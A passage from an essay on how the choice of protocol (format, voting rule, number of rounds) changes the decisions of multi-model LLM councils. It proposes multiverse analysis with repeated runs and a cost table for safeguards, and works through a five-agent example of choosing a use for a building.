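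A random pick among three answers would keep a third of such ideas on average, so the selector did about as well as chance, and the two councils that wrote a new answer did worse. Peer review also kept about a third of the good ideas that several models had proposed. Krishnan sees this as a bias towards consensus and compares it with Stasser and Titus's finding in the 1980s that human groups mostly discuss information that several members already have.

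The evidence for this tilt is weaker than the evidence that councils lose ideas. Krishnan notes that there were few shared ideas, and the finding that the selector kept only 24% of them looks wrong. Picking one of three answers at random should keep an idea that appears in at least two of them at least two thirds of the time. Either the selector happened to avoid the answers with shared ideas, or the matching of ideas to final answers missed many of the shared ones.

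Losing disagreement also affects the people who read the answer. Liu cites experiments by Tsuchiya and colleagues in which people relied too much on a panel of AI advisers when the advisers agreed, but were better at judging when to rely on the panel if a single adviser dissented.

### Running every defensible protocol

Statisticians can check choices of this kind by repeating an analysis with every reasonable way of preparing the data and reporting all the results, as *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) proposes. Comparing the results shows how robust a finding is and which choices it depends on.

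Steegen and colleagues used a published finding that fertility is linked to religiosity in opposite directions among single women and women in relationships. The original analysis of the first study gave p = 0.012, below the usual threshold of 0.05. They listed five choices in preparing the data, such as which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile and whether a woman who is dating counts as single. Of the 120 consistent combinations of these choices, only seven gave a significant result. Spector points out in *Multiverse Analysis Can Increase Research Integrity* that a multiverse analysis involves similar work to trying many analyses and hiding the failures, except that it reports every result.

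For a group of language models, the equivalent is to run every defensible protocol on the same case and report how often the decision holds. Suppose five agents have to choose a use for an empty building: a clinic, a library or flats. The designer can defend two formats, three voting rules and two round counts, which makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 protocols. They give these results:

| Format and number of rounds | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda |
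|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, one | clinic | clinic | clinic |
| Simultaneous, three | clinic | clinic | clinic |
| Sequential, one | clinic | clinic | clinic |
| Sequential, three | library | library | library |

The group chooses the clinic under nine of the twelve protocols (75%). The table is more useful than the percentage because it shows where the decision changes. The voting rule makes no difference here, but a longer discussion in turns does. If all three library results had been in the Borda column, the designer would have had to think about the voting rule instead.

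Two discussions are enough to cover all twelve protocols, provided that the early rankings stay out of the discussion and the prompts don't mention how many rounds remain. In each discussion, the agents can rank the options after the first round and again after the third, and a program can count each set of rankings under all three rules. The three library results therefore all come from one set of rankings in one discussion, and in another run of the same protocol the agents might have chosen the clinic.

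The designer therefore has to repeat both discussions to check whether the difference between the protocols exceeds the noise floor. Suppose that after three rounds and a Borda count, the simultaneous format chooses the clinic in nine of ten runs. If the sequential format chooses it in seven of ten, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time. If it does so in only two of ten, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 0.5% of the time, so the format probably matters.

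Single runs can mislead outside group decisions too. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) reports ten runs of one fixed configuration on each of four cases. Under a rule set in advance, a verdict was stable if at least eight runs agreed. Three of the four cases failed this test.

The result also depends on which protocols are on the list. If the designer added two, four and five rounds to the simultaneous format only, and the group chose the clinic under all nine new protocols, agreement would rise from 75% to 86% without any new evidence about the sequential format. The designer should therefore write the list before running anything and leave out protocols that nobody would defend on their own, such as approval voting that lets the first agent decide most cases. This still requires judgement. *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026) notes that researchers' choices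 are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical basis.

Testing every combination of a long list of settings soon takes too many runs, so it makes sense to vary only the settings most likely to matter. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), AI agents did this for published research papers. They combined the four to eight most consequential choices for each paper and kept the rest at a default, which gave 1,755 combinations in total. The direction of a finding mostly held, but its statistical significance often did not, usually because of one or two choices. For one paper, all 216 combinations gave an effect in the published direction, but only 30% of those effects were significant.

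All twelve protocols can agree on a wrong decision, because if all five agents share a mistake, every protocol will probably repeat it. When the protocols disagree, it is better to have a person look at the case than to adopt the option most protocols choose, since a vote among protocols is itself another protocol.

### What the safeguards cost

With five agents and three rounds, one discussion takes 15 responses, and the final rankings bring the total to 20. The table compares four safeguards on that basis.

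| Safeguard | What it does | What it leaves open | Model responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Lets others examine the rules | The designer may have chosen after seeing results | 20 |
| Advance commitment | Stops the designer from choosing case by case | The committed protocol may be arbitrary or bad | 20 |
| Random speaking order | Stops the designer from favouring a speaker | The draw can still decide a case | 20 |
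| Multiverse, one run each | Shows which choices may matter | Differences may be noise | 50 |
| Multiverse, ten runs each | Separates protocol effects from noise | Shared mistakes and the choice of list | 500 |

Disclosure takes no extra computation, although a company may have to reveal prompts it would rather keep secret. It should cover the protocols the designer tried and dropped, since a full description of the final one doesn't show that eleven others came before it. Published code doesn't always make a protocol easy to understand. For example, a reader would have to go through several functions of llm-council to find out that the average ranks are never passed to the chair.

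An advance commitment needs to specify the models and their versions, the prompts, the answer extraction, the tie-break and the treatment of failed runs. Its main drawback is that a designer who discovers a flaw has to keep using the protocol until the next version or announce an exception. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* gives an example of an exception. After the unstable results, the plan called for at least ten runs per case and configuration, but a later stage used five runs on each of 12 cases. The researchers recorded this as a deliberate change, so readers can decide whether they accept the reason.

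The speaking order is easy to randomize, but a designer who can redraw it can keep drawing until they get the order they want. Naming a public source of random numbers in advance would prevent this.

Five hundred responses per decision would be too many for most uses, but a designer doesn't have to check every case. An insurer could run the multiverse of twelve protocols on 100 randomly chosen claims. If all twelve agreed on 80 of them, the insurer could estimate that they would agree on 80% of all claims, give or take about 8 percentage points. It could then use one committed protocol for ordinary claims and run all twelve only on appeals.

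### When dependence on the protocol is no defect

A designer might reply that some rule has to settle every case, and that different rules will give different answers. A court that requires unanimity convicts fewer people than one that requires a majority, and few people consider this a flaw in unanimity. Similarly, Steegen and colleagues see no problem in reporting a single analysis of data if its choices are sound and justifiable, but they observe that the choices are often arbitrary.

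The reply is right when the designer has a reason for the rule that doesn't depend on who wins. Unanimity makes sense when a wrong approval does much more harm than a wrong refusal. Borda makes sense when the aim is an option most people can accept. For questions with an answer key, higher accuracy on new questions is enough reason to choose a rule. Microsoft has some evidence of this kind for Critique. gauravanand reports that, on 100 research tasks with five runs each, Critique scored 2.6 points higher than the single-model version on factual accuracy and 3.3 points higher on breadth and depth, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. That supports adding a reviewer, but it doesn't show that using a second company's model is better than another pass by the first model.

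The reply is much weaker for settings that nobody has a reason to prefer. There is seldom a reason to let GPT-4.1 speak before Claude, list one model's answer first, or stop after three rounds instead of four. If such a setting changes who gets paid, the outcome is arbitrary even if the designer fixed the setting in advance and applied it to everyone. A reason is also weaker if the designer gives it after seeing the results, because almost any protocol has something in its favour and the designer can usually find an argument for the preferred one.

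Good reasons also shorten the list of protocols to test. In the building example, a designer who wants the most widely acceptable option can drop plurality and instant runoff. Three of the four remaining protocols choose the clinic. If the designer also wants the agents to form their first opinions independently, only the two simultaneous protocols remain, and both choose the clinic. The decision then no longer depends on an unjustified choice, provided the designer settled on both reasons before seeing the table.
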